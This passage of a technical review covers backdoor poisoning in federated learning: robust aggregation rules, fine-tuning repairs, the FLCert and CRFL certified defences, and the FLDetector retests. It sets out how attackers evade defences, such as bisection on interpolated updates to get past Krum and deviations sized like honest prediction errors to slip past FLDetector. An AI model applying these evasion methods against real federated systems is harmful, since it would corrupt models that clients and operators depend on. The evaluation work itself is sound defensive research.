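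Multi-Metrics is an outlier detector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, compare each client's model with the global one by Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all parameters. For each metric, the server adds up the differences between one client's value and everyone else's. This gives client $i$ a list of three sums, $x_i$, which the server combines into a score:

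$$s_i = \sqrt{x_i^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x_i} .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these lists across the clients. Multiplying by its inverse puts the three metrics on a common scale and accounts for the correlation between them. The server discards a fixed share of clients with the highest scores and averages the updates from the rest. Because $\Sigma$ is computed from all clients, including malicious ones, malicious updates also affect the weight of each metric.

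Combining three metrics helped against one difficult attack, which kept its updates short and used unusual images as triggers. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 54% to 67% of the time against each metric alone, but 3% of the time against all three together. Across four attacks, Multi-Metrics kept the success rate between 0.56% and 9.98%. Huang and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew the defence, but all four attacks were older than Multi-Metrics, so none was designed to pass its combined score.

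### How the attacker finds the gap

The attacker wants the largest $\delta$ that the server will accept. Under norm bounding, the attacker knows the limit $M$, so it only has to scale its update to exactly that length. With eight malicious clients among 20, the attack succeeded at every limit that Fenaux and colleagues tried. The stricter limits delayed the backdoor and reduced the model's accuracy by up to 20%.

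Scaling also works against median-of-means, in which the server divides the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates, and takes the median of the averages for each parameter. Suppose three groups would average 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 if every client were honest, with a median of 1.0. If an attacker in the third group sends a very large negative value, that group's average falls far below the others and the median becomes 0.9. The change to one parameter is small, but the attacker can make a similar change to every parameter at once, always in the direction that helps the backdoor.

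For Krum, which applies the single update closest to its neighbours, the attacker interpolates. It trains a backdoored update $x_m$ and mixes it with the honest average $\bar{x}$:

$$x' = \alpha x_m + (1-\alpha)\bar{x} .$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more of the backdoor into the update but also moves the update further from the honest ones. The attacker can find the largest acceptable $\alpha$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

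In the earlier seven-client example, the honest updates averaged 1.07. Suppose the backdoor calls for an update of 0. Krum would reject the attacker's update of 0.53 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.25$, but would select 0.93 at $\alpha = 0.125$. Halving the search interval further raises $\alpha$ to about 0.156 and brings the update to just above 0.90. Without the attack, Krum would have selected 1.0. A model with millions of parameters gives the attacker much more room to shift the update, as the Min-Max attack showed.

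In most of the experiments, Fenaux and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ with a quicker formula. With one malicious client, Krum selected the malicious update in every round, and $\alpha$ stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. About half of each selected update was therefore the honest average, which contains information from 19 clients instead of one. As a result, the backdoored model reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 70% when Krum rejected a non-adaptive backdoor, so monitoring accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

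Scaling and mixing may not be enough when a defence checks several properties, as FLAME and Multi-Metrics do. The attacker's best acceptable update may then lie off the line between the backdoored update and the honest average. In principle, the attacker can optimise the update directly, as AutoAdapt does, but use the simulated server's decision as the constraint where AutoAdapt uses an estimated range.

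### Results for single defences

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them malicious. Fenaux and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's label to more than half of the images containing the trigger. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients with which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | Malicious clients | Attack success rate |
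|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% |

Median-of-means limited a single attacker to a success rate of 6%, but two attackers achieved 99.8%. Repeating the rule with ten random groupings and averaging the results made almost no difference, with rates of 4% and 99.8%.

Defeating Multi-Metrics took the most attackers, though the test did not include a run with three. With two malicious clients, the result for FLAME was only just above the 50% mark. Krauß and Dmitrienko's experiments, in which FLAME also failed, used nine malicious clients out of 20. In Nguyen and colleagues' own adaptive tests of FLAME, at least 40% of clients were malicious and the attack success rate was 0%. The difference is probably due more to the design of the attack than to the number of attackers, although the datasets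 also differed.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks for 13 defences but never ran six of them. The six untested attacks may well work, but they are not evidence that the defences fail.

### Adding fine-tuning

The hammer in these experiments is a version of super-fine-tuning, a method that *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) introduced for models trained in one place. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on clean examples, usually in small steps. Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls step size. The large steps are meant to remove the backdoor, and the clean examples are meant to preserve the model's ordinary performance.

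The method destroyed the model's accuracy without removing the backdoor when it was applied unchanged to a federated model. Fenaux and colleagues therefore limited the length of the gradient at each step and called the result clipped super-fine-tuning. The server applies it once, after federated training has finished. In the main test, it used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training set.

Fine-tuning alone was not enough. It brought the attack's success rate below 50% in only one of eight tests. The tests covered four numbers of attackers and two kinds of trigger (a small patch and a faint image blended into the picture). The next table shows what fine-tuning added to different rules when eight clients were malicious and the trigger was a patch. All figures are percentages.

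| Rule during training | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 | 99 | 82 |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Median-of-means | 100 | 91 | 82 |
| Norm bounding | 100 | 84 | 84 |
| Krum | 100 | 36 | 76 |

FLAME and Multi-Metrics also kept attack success rates below 50% when combined with fine-tuning, at about 14% and 27%. Norm bounding and both forms of median-of-means did not. All six combinations paired a hammer with an anvil, so using one defence of each kind is not enough. According to the theory, the three that failed must still accept updates with a larger $\delta$ than fine-tuning can handle.

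Fenaux and colleagues tested Krum with fine-tuning most thoroughly. It passed all eight tests on CIFAR-10 and also worked when they divided the images unevenly, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In that setting, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time before fine-tuning and less than half the time afterwards. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack's final success rate rose from 9% with one attacker to 24% with eight. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MNIST by at most 0.59 percentage points.

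The loss of accuracy was greater on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning usually reduced the accuracy of models trained with Krum by 1 to 4 percentage points, but Krum had already reduced it during training. The final models scored 70% to 76%, which was 7 to 12 points below models that were trained with a plain average under the same kind of attack and had not been fine-tuned. A server that chose this combination would lose this accuracy even if nobody attacked.

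Fine-tuning removed more backdoors when the server had only 500 clean images than when it had 2,000. Median-of-means passed seven of the eight tests instead of three, and norm bounding passed six instead of four. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the smaller set and overwrites more of what it had learned, including the backdoor. Fine-tuning also overwrote useful knowledge, since the models trained with Krum ended at 57% to 64% accuracy. Some of its success therefore comes from general damage to the model.

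### What "undefeated" means

Fenaux and colleagues describe the three successful combinations as undefeated, but this depends on the 50% mark. In the worst case for Krum, the backdoor worked on 36% of triggered images, whereas models that resisted the backdoor during training gave the attacker's label to only about 2% to 4%. An attacker who can submit several images needs only one to succeed. If the outcomes were independent, five attempts at a 36% success rate would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

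The mark also exaggerates the difference between FLAME alone, which counts as broken at 56%, and Krum with fine-tuning, which counts as undefeated at 36%. The more informative difference is that FLAME faced two attackers, while Krum with fine-tuning faced eight.

The main results are averages of three runs, which can also conceal failures. In *PVBRF-ID*, MultiKrum's average attack success rate was 40%, but the backdoor worked almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. With a 50% threshold, that would count as a successful defence. Fenaux and colleagues give more detail in a separate test of Krum with different amounts of clean data, where the only individual run above 50% had 100 clean images. They also note that the results varied widely between runs, even with 2,000 images.

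Hammer and Anvil chose the limit on the gradient by experiment, using different values for different defences and amounts of data, and needed no limit on MNIST. A real server could not choose the limit this way, because without knowing the trigger it could not measure which setting removed the backdoor. It could still use accuracy to tell when to stop, because the attack success rate levelled off at about the same time.

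### Does distance decide what survives?

Fenaux and colleagues did not build a separate attack against the combined defences. They argue that none is necessary, because their attack already sends the largest $\delta$ that the robust rule accepts, and a large $\delta$ is the hardest for fine-tuning to remove. If so, the best attack on the rule is also the best attack on the combination.

The paper's own results with older attacks do not support this. Model replacement, the boosted attack described earlier, sends very large updates, while Neurotoxin makes small changes, mainly to parameters that honest clients rarely alter. In theory, fine-tuning should remove Neurotoxin's backdoor more easily than model replacement's. But when the server used a plain average, Neurotoxin's backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time after fine-tuning, while the success rate of model replacement fell from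 nearly 100% to 6% or less.

In theory, Krum should also have stopped model replacement, because the malicious update is so large. Instead the attack succeeded during training, and one version reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning then restored accuracy to 73% and cut the attack success rate to 14%. The combined defence therefore worked, but because of fine-tuning rather than Krum.

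One possible explanation is that $\delta$ measures an update in a single round, whereas a backdoor's durability depends on how the attacker built it over many rounds and which parameters it uses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, designed an attack to last longer. It combines more of the trigger's parts so that the model learns a more complete pattern, which is harder for later honest updates to dilute. Fine-tuning differs from further rounds of honest training, but the attack gives another reason to think that durability and distance can vary separately.

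Fenaux and colleagues tried one attack aimed at fine-tuning. They adapted Forget-Me-Not, a method for making backdoors survive super-fine-tuning in centrally trained models, to federated learning with eight malicious clients and no robust rule. Fine-tuning cut its success rate from 95.5% to 35.7%. In the same setting, an ordinary patch backdoor that was not designed to survive fine-tuning still worked 99% of the time. An attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that isn't, so this failure probably reflects a poor adaptation rather than a strong defence.

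A better test would include fine-tuning in the rehearsal. The attacker could fine-tune a copy of the model on clean images it holds, measure how much of the backdoor remained, and choose the update whose backdoor survived best among those Krum would accept. This would take much more computation than interpolation, but the attacker could reduce it by rehearsing in only some rounds.

No other group appears to have published an attack on the combined defences. Other work suggests that changing the trigger would be a promising first step for a new attack. *BackDFL* (2026) compares attacks on decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models directly instead of through a server, and also uses 50% as the threshold for failure. Neurotoxin passed that threshold in 21% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data split. Two attacks that optimise their triggers passed it more often,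 A3FL in 35% and IBA in 75%. Fenaux and colleagues tested Neurotoxin but neither of the others. An optimised trigger can exploit features that the model already responds to, so the attacker may need to change the model less, and fine-tuning may leave those features in place.

### The need for clean data

The hammer also requires a set of clean, labelled examples on the server, which many federated systems lack. Companies and hospitals often choose federated learning because they cannot collect such data centrally. In the experiments, the server's images came from the same collection as the clients' images. Fenaux and colleagues expect a real server to obtain its examples separately, but those examples might then differ from the clients' data, and fine-tuning on them could make the model worse for some clients.

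If the server has enough good data, it may hardly need the clients. Fenaux and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where a model trained only on the server's 2,400 images reached 94.67% accuracy. The federated models reached at least 97.39% after fine-tuning, so the clients helped a little.

Other defences may need fewer clean examples. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses them to test each client's model during training instead of repairing the final one. The server trains every submitted model to unlearn the clean examples and looks for clients whose error changes unusually. With ten clean images, six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, succeeded 0.53% of the time on average. An attacker who knew about this check could also run it before submitting a model.

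Checking clients during training can also keep backdoors out of the versions of the model released before training ends. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with Krum contained a working backdoor until the server fine-tuned it at the end. Every client that received the model before then had the backdoored version, so a service that releases new versions while training continues would have to fine-tune each one first.

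## FLCert and CRFL: defences with a certificate

Three of the combined defences in *Hammer and Anvil* kept backdoors below the 50% mark in the tests, but a better attack might still defeat them. A certified defence instead proves that, for a given input such as one photograph, the model's answer would be the same whatever the attacker did during training, provided the attack stayed within a stated limit. The proof covers every attack within that limit, even if the attacker knows the defence or sees every honest update.

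The proofs for Krum and trimmed mean bound the error in the model's parameters, but even a small error there may change a prediction. A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction for a given input. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds. No attack within the limit can push accuracy on the test set below this figure.

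### Voting between groups

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes a limit only on the number of malicious clients. The server assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so they cannot move to another group. Each group trains its own model with any federated method, such as plain averaging or Krum. To classify an input, the system runs every group's model and returns the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the lowest number.

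Each client belongs to one group, so $m$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $m$ models. The remaining models must be identical to those trained without the attack, so FLCert fixes the random seed used in training.

Suppose there are 21 groups, of which 14 vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog". In the worst case, three attackers belong to three different "cat" groups and turn all three votes to "dog". The result is then 11 to 10, so the answer is still "cat". A fourth attacker could make it 10 to 11. The certificate for this input therefore covers three attackers. In general, if the winning class has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up has $n_z$, the number of attackers covered is

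$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The votes on a real server may already include the attackers' influence, but the same arithmetic works in reverse. If the count is 14 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and at most three clients are malicious, then without them "cat" would have had at least 11 votes and "dog" at most 10.

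Cao and colleagues also describe a version with random groups that may overlap. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 clients out of 100, so the server trains models for only a sample of the possible groups and estimates how all of them would vote. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and in the experiments the chance that at least one certificate in a test set was wrong was at most 0.1%. With few groups, the estimate is too uncertain to be useful. This version could not certify any answer against even one attacker when it used 20 groups on CIFAR-10 or 15 groups on motion data from 30 people's smartphones.

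The main experiments divided the MNIST images among 1,000 clients in 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, the version with separate groups had a certified accuracy of 81% when the data were evenly distributed and about 74% when they were not. Plain averaging had a certified accuracy of zero with a single malicious client, because one client can change the average by any amount.

With a fixed number of groups, FLCert can only certify a prediction against a fixed number of malicious clients, however large the federation is. With 500 separate groups, even a unanimous vote cannot be certified against more than 250 attackers, whether the federation has 1,000 clients or ten million phones. If 0.01% of the ten million phones were malicious, the 1,000 attackers would be spread over about 86% of the groups, and no prediction could be certified.

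### Voting between noisy copies

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains only one model and places the limit on the backdoor. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual and then clips the global model, scaling its parameter vector down to length $\rho$ if it is longer. Norm bounding, by contrast, clips each client's update. The server then adds random noise to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients. After the last round, it clips the model again and makes 1,000 noisy copies, which vote on each input. If the top answer's lead is too small to rule out chance, the system gives no answer.

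The noise makes a slightly poisoned model hard to distinguish from a clean one. Suppose an attack moves the final model by a distance $D$. The noisy copies of the clean and the poisoned model then form two clouds whose centres are $D$ apart. If $D$ is small compared with the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, the clouds largely overlap, so the two votes must be similar. Xie and colleagues prove a result which implies that the winner stays the same if

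$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2} \le -\log\!\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes. If these are 70% and 10%, $D$ can be at most about $0.8\sigma$. The experiments used $\sigma = 0.01$, which allows a shift of 0.008 in a model whose length may exceed 2.

The rest of the proof limits how far the attackers could have moved the model. The result is a certified radius, the largest trigger for which the guarantee holds, measured by how much it changes each poisoned example. For $R$ identical attackers and a given vote, the radius is proportional to

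$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,r} .$$

$p$ is each attacker's weight in the average, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the attacker scales up its update, and $r$ is the share of its training examples it poisons. Doubling the number of attackers therefore halves the radius.

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on digits, letters and loan records with 20 to 50 clients. They plotted certified accuracy against the size of the trigger, with a separate curve for each number of attackers. As the theory predicts, the certified radius shrank with more attackers, more poisoned data or a larger scaling factor. It grew greatly when they replaced the plain average with a rule that gives outlying updates less weight.

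In theory, honest training after the attack should also increase the radius without limit, but the largest radius did not grow in the experiments. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the computer's rounding, but exact arithmetic would hardly have helped. Each later round multiplies the bound on the attack's effect by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For MNIST, $\rho/\sigma$ was above 200, so this factor differed from 1 by less than one part in $10^{8000}$.

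### What the attacker must not do

The two certificates cover very different attackers.

| | FLCert | CRFL |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Number of malicious clients | Number of malicious clients, size of trigger, share of poisoned examples, scaling factor |
| What attackers may send | Anything | Updates from training on poisoned examples, multiplied by a fixed factor |
| When they may attack | In any round | In one round, all together |
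| Type of model | Any classifier | One with a smooth, convex loss, such as logistic regression |

Xie and colleagues suggest that their proof could be extended to attacks at regular intervals. The proof needs a constant that measures how strongly a change in the data affects the gradient, and they note that nobody has an efficient way to calculate it for neural networks. In the experiments, they calculated it only for changes to the inputs, so the reported radii don't account for the false labels that a backdoor attacker also uses.

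An attacker who knows CRFL's assumptions can break them by attacking in two rounds or by sending an update that did not come from training. Cao and colleagues therefore give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 67.5% for CRFL with four attackers among ten clients, and 73.1% for the method it proposes. The 67.5% applies only to attackers who keep to CRFL's assumptions. An attacker can get around FLCert's certificate only by controlling more clients than it covers, which may be easy where one computer can register many fake phones.

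### The cost in accuracy and computing

Certified defences reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation methods on CIFAR-10 images distributed unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging and norm bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy, while an ensemble defence like FLCert reached 74.2% and CRFL 64.1%. CRFL's proof also does not cover the neural networks that people normally use for such images, so a server using it could lose 22.5 percentage points of accuracy and still not have a valid certificate.

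The ensemble loses accuracy because each of its models learns from less data. In the MNIST experiments, 60,000 images divided among 500 groups left about 120 per model. With more groups, the ensemble can tolerate more attackers, but each model is less accurate. Groups of two clients are also too small for Krum or trimmed mean, which could otherwise have given each group some protection of its own.

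Each client helps train only one of the 500 models, which limits its work. A small group's model also converged in under 100 rounds, while a single model trained by all the clients took about 1,000. When Cao and colleagues gave each client the same amount of work as in ordinary training, certified accuracy against 100 attackers was 73%, one point below the best that more training could achieve. The greater burden comes after training, when someone has to store all 500 models and run every one of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel. Shejwalkar and colleagues list the memory needed on clients' devices as one obstacle to using certified defences.

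CRFL avoids this overhead during training, but a larger certified radius requires more noise. Fang and Chen tested CRFL against their own backdoor attack. It stopped the attack once the noise was strong enough for the radius to cover the trigger, but accuracy then fell sharply.

### Why measured robustness differs

FLCert's formula assumes that every corrupted model votes for the runner-up class on each input. A backdoor has a fixed target, so it usually needs more votes. In the example with 14 votes for "cat" and 7 for "dog", four attackers could make "dog" win. A backdoor targeting "bird", which has no votes, needs at least seven corrupted groups, which would produce a three-way tie at 7 votes each. The model is therefore more robust against this backdoor than its certificate indicates.

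A certified accuracy of zero doesn't mean that a successful attack exists. When Cao and colleagues ran known attacks, a single model generally did as well as FLCert or better when few clients were malicious, but FLCert did better when many were. The exception was FLTrust, which resisted the attacks whether or not the clients were split into groups.

The certificate can also be too cautious because it treats a whole group as compromised if it contains one attacker. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how much this can matter in centralised training when the attacker can only change labels. With 12 groups, counting votes alone could never certify more than 6 changed labels, but the paper certified 356 on MNIST by also calculating how many changes each model could withstand. With 1,200 groups it certified only 82,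 and a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than the ensemble of the same kind of model.

These figures do not apply directly to federated learning, where a malicious client can do much more than change labels. They still suggest that fewer, more robust groups might be better than many fragile ones. Proving this would require limiting what one client can do to its own group, perhaps with norm bounding. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLCert does not use what is known about each group's training method.

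### Certified methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended certificates to more tasks and more kinds of attack. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) apply group voting to agents that learn by trial and error, such as a program that balances a pole on a cart. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the vote works as in FLCert. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a force, the system takes the geometric median of the groups' choices, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups, they can move this action only a limited distance. When each group also used robust aggregation, rewards under attack were close to those of plain averaging with no attack. However, the method still trains one model per group.

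Two methods for centralised training address other gaps. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) follows a single training run and calculates lower and upper limits for every parameter, given the poisoning that the attacker is allowed. Each operation takes at most four times as much computation as usual, so the method needs far less computation than training hundreds of models, but its limits are looser than those of slower methods. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies an answer against poisoned training data and an altered test input together, whereas FLCert treats a picture with a trigger as a new input that needs its own certificate. This made little difference in Cao and colleagues' tests, since a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's answer.

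*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest improvement for federated learning by changing how the server forms the groups. If each client has pictures of only two digits, a random group may contain no examples of some digits, and its model will vote wrongly on those digits. The server in *CARVY-FL* has every client train briefly, clusters the clients by their updates, and builds each group from one member of every cluster. The experiments used MNIST with 100 clients, 20 groups and 50 images per client. The table gives the largest number of attackers at which certified accuracy stayed above each level.

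| Certified accuracy above | FLCert | CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Nine attackers is almost the most that any vote among 20 groups can withstand, so the models must have agreed nearly unanimously on more than 60% of the images. Accuracy without an attack was similar, at 90.2% for CARVY-FL and 89.7% for FLCert. Grouping similar clients together instead reduced accuracy to 26.7%. The new grouping therefore tolerates more attackers without a further loss of accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the number of models. Nakada and colleagues used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and Khan and colleagues consider MNIST inherently robust to poisoning. Models are less likely to agree closely on more difficult images.

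Nakada and colleagues also ran a backdoor attack, with 500 images per client. With eight attackers, the attack success rate on MNIST was about 50% lower under CARVY-FL than under FLCert. With ten or eleven attackers, CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than FLCert. The test placed each attacker in a different CARVY-FL group, so ten attackers controlled half the votes, whereas FLCert's hash function spread ten attackers across 8.7 groups on average.

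The new grouping also weakens the proof. Nakada and colleagues concede that a malicious client could send a false first update to influence which cluster it joins, but that update could also change the clusters and move honest clients between groups. The formula assumes that $m$ attackers affect at most $m$ groups, which is true only if attackers cannot change which groups the honest clients are in. FLCert's hash function ensures this, but clustering by updates does not, so the certified accuracies for CARVY-FL hold only if attackers behave honestly until the server has formed the groups.

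## FLDetector tested again: common faults in defence evaluations

A certificate comes with explicit limits, but most defences have only experiments to support them, so their claims depend on which datasets, attacks and measures the researchers chose. FLDetector, a method for finding malicious clients, shows how much these choices matter. In *FLDetector* (2022), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested the method on three datasets against four attacks, and it found nearly all the attackers. When Khan and colleagues tested it again in 2025, it missed every attacker on one of the same datasets.

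### Predicting a client's next update

Most detectors compare clients with one another, but FLDetector compares each client's updates with its own past updates. An honest client applies the same procedure to the same data in every round, so its updates change only because the global model changes, and the server can predict them. Updates that an attacker makes up are harder to predict.

Each client sends a gradient $g_i^t$, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and the server subtracts the combined gradient from the model. If client $i$ calculates its gradient honestly from all its data, two successive gradients satisfy

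$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$. The matrix $H_i^t$, an averaged Hessian, describes how the client's gradient responds as the model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$. The server cannot calculate it without the client's data. Instead it estimates one matrix for all clients, $\hat{H}^t$, from the last ten changes in the global model and in the combined gradient. (It uses L-BFGS, a standard technique from numerical optimisation.) The prediction is then

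$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The server measures the distance between this prediction and what the client sends, scales it by the other clients' distances, and averages it over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. A statistical test then checks whether the scores fall into more than one cluster. If they don't, the server expels nobody. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, expels the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

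Suppose the model has one parameter, which has just risen by 0.1, and the estimated Hessian is 2. An honest client that last sent −1.0 should now send about −1.0 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.8. If it sends −0.78, the mismatch is 0.02. An attacker that last sent 3.0 should now send about 3.2. If it instead computes a new attack and sends 2.5, the mismatch is 0.7.

FLDetector measures consistency, so a harmful client can pass if its updates are consistent. Like an honest client, a client that trains normally on mislabelled pictures sends the gradient of a fixed error function, so its updates should be about as predictable. Zhang, Cao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that malicious clients send something other than their true gradient.

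### The original results

The hardest of the three datasets was FEMNIST, which contains 62 kinds of handwritten characters and is already divided by writer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used 300 writers as clients and made 28% of them malicious. They tested FLDetector on all 16 combinations of four attacks and four aggregation rules, and it missed no attackers. It wrongly flagged up to 20% of the honest clients, mainly when the server used a plain average. The researchers suggest that a robust rule gives a better estimate of the true combined gradient, and so a better prediction.

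The correction for the model's movement was essential. Without it, the detector predicted that each client would repeat its last update, and detection accuracy against a boosted backdoor under plain averaging fell from 85% to 7%. A detector that flagged nobody would have scored 72%.

Removing the flagged clients restored the model almost completely. On CIFAR-10, with the median as the aggregation rule, the attack by Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector brought it back to 65.9%. The backdoor from *A Little Is Enough* worked 95.2% of the time without FLDetector and 1.8% of the time with it.

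Some weaknesses were already visible. With 100 clients, detection began to deteriorate above 30 attackers for the Fang attack and above 20 for *A Little Is Enough*. It also deteriorated when the data became uneven enough. In another test, the attackers alternated between attacking for 50 rounds and behaving honestly for 50. Their scores rose quickly when an attack started and returned to the honest level when it stopped. FLDetector still caught them about ten rounds after the first attack began.

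The paper also includes an adaptive attack. Each malicious client minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert g_i^t - \hat{g}_i^t \rVert ,$$

so a smaller $\lambda$ brings its update closer to the prediction. Zhang, Cao and colleagues applied this to the boosted backdoor on CIFAR-10. Detection became less accurate as $\lambda$ fell, but so did the attack's effect, and the backdoor's success rate stayed low. They conclude that FLDetector withstands adaptive attacks.

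This is the kind of weighted penalty that Krauß and colleagues later replaced with constraints in AutoAdapt. Its drawback is that the attacker makes the attack less harmful to camouflage it more than is needed to pass the server's checks.

### The second test

Khan and colleagues first repeated the detection test with slightly altered images or labels, to make the tasks harder. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector still caught every attacker and flagged no honest clients. On FEMNIST it flagged no clients, so its false positive rate was 0% and its false negative rate was 100%. Because a fifth of the clients were malicious, its detection accuracy would still have been 80%.

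Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to heterogeneity, as they did with trimmed mean, because FEMNIST's writers differ from each other more than clients that split MNIST between them. This is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because the original test also used FEMNIST and missed no attackers. The new test added noise to the data, had a smaller share of attackers and used different training settings. It is unclear which of these differences mattered, because Khan and colleagues took their results for unaltered data from the original paper. The new test produced no false positives, which suggests that the scores no longer formed two clusters. When that happens, FLDetector stops before it compares any clients.

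Other researchers have reported similar problems. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and also attributed this to uneven data. It proposes tracing attackers after training, starting from an input that the trained model misclassified. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) found that existing detectors often flag honest clients as malicious, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks happen together.

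### An attack that copies the honest error

The new adaptive attack drops the weight $\lambda$. The attacker works out the server's prediction for its own client and adds a harmful deviation of a fixed length:

$$g_{\text{mal}}^t = \hat{g}_{\text{mal}}^t + r\,\frac{D}{\lVert D \rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{g}_k^t - g_k^t \rVert .$$

$D$ is a harmful direction, which Khan and colleagues choose using Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's methods, and $r$ is the average mismatch over the $N$ clients. The malicious client's update therefore differs from its predicted update by as much as a typical client's does. An attacker that takes part in every round can calculate the prediction, because it receives each global model and can infer the combined gradients from the differences between them. Without access to the honest updates, it could estimate $r$ by training its own clients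 honestly.

In the one-parameter example, honest clients' updates differ from the server's predictions by 0.02, so an attacker's can differ by as much without looking unusual. These deviations add up because the server bases each prediction on the client's own last update. An attacker that starts from an honest gradient and adds 0.02 in the same direction every round is 2.0 away from honest training after 100 rounds. A robust aggregation rule might still limit the damage, and FLDetector was designed to be used with one.

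The table gives the detection errors when 20% of clients were malicious. "Single-step" means clients calculate one gradient per round, and "multi-step" means they train for longer before sending an update, as in federated averaging.

| Dataset | Attackers missed, single-step | Honest clients expelled, single-step | Attackers missed, multi-step | Honest clients expelled, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
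| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Across all the datasets, training methods and shares of attackers from 5% to 20%, FLDetector missed some attackers in 30 of 32 cases, and all of them in 20. The FEMNIST results provide little evidence about the new attack, because FLDetector had already missed every attacker there without it. The MNIST results are more informative, because FLDetector had been perfect on that dataset without the attack.

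FLDetector can also leave the server more vulnerable. In the single-step MNIST case, the server expels 36 of 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to 31%. A server using trimmed mean set up for 20% attackers would no longer have enough protection. Khan and colleagues report only the detection errors for this attack, so their results show that it evades FLDetector but not how much accuracy the model then loses.

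### Six faults in 50 papers

This retest was part of a larger 2025 review. An earlier paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), examined the datasets, data splits, training algorithms and attacks in 50 papers that proposed defences. The 2025 review also covers the scale of the experiments and how papers report results, and it identifies six common faults.

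| Fault | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% |
| Data distributed uniformly across clients | about 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% |
| No test in the cross-device setting | 76% |
| Only simple attacks, such as label flipping or random noise | about 40% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

To measure the effects, Khan and colleagues retested trimmed mean and FedRecover as well as FLDetector. FedRecover, designed by the same four researchers as FLDetector, repairs a model after an attack. During the original training, the server stores every update and every global model. Once a detector has identified the attackers, the server restarts training without them. It estimates most of the remaining clients' updates from the stored ones, using the same kind of Hessian correction as FLDetector, so that those clients don't have to repeat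 all their work. It requests real updates in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and in the last few rounds.

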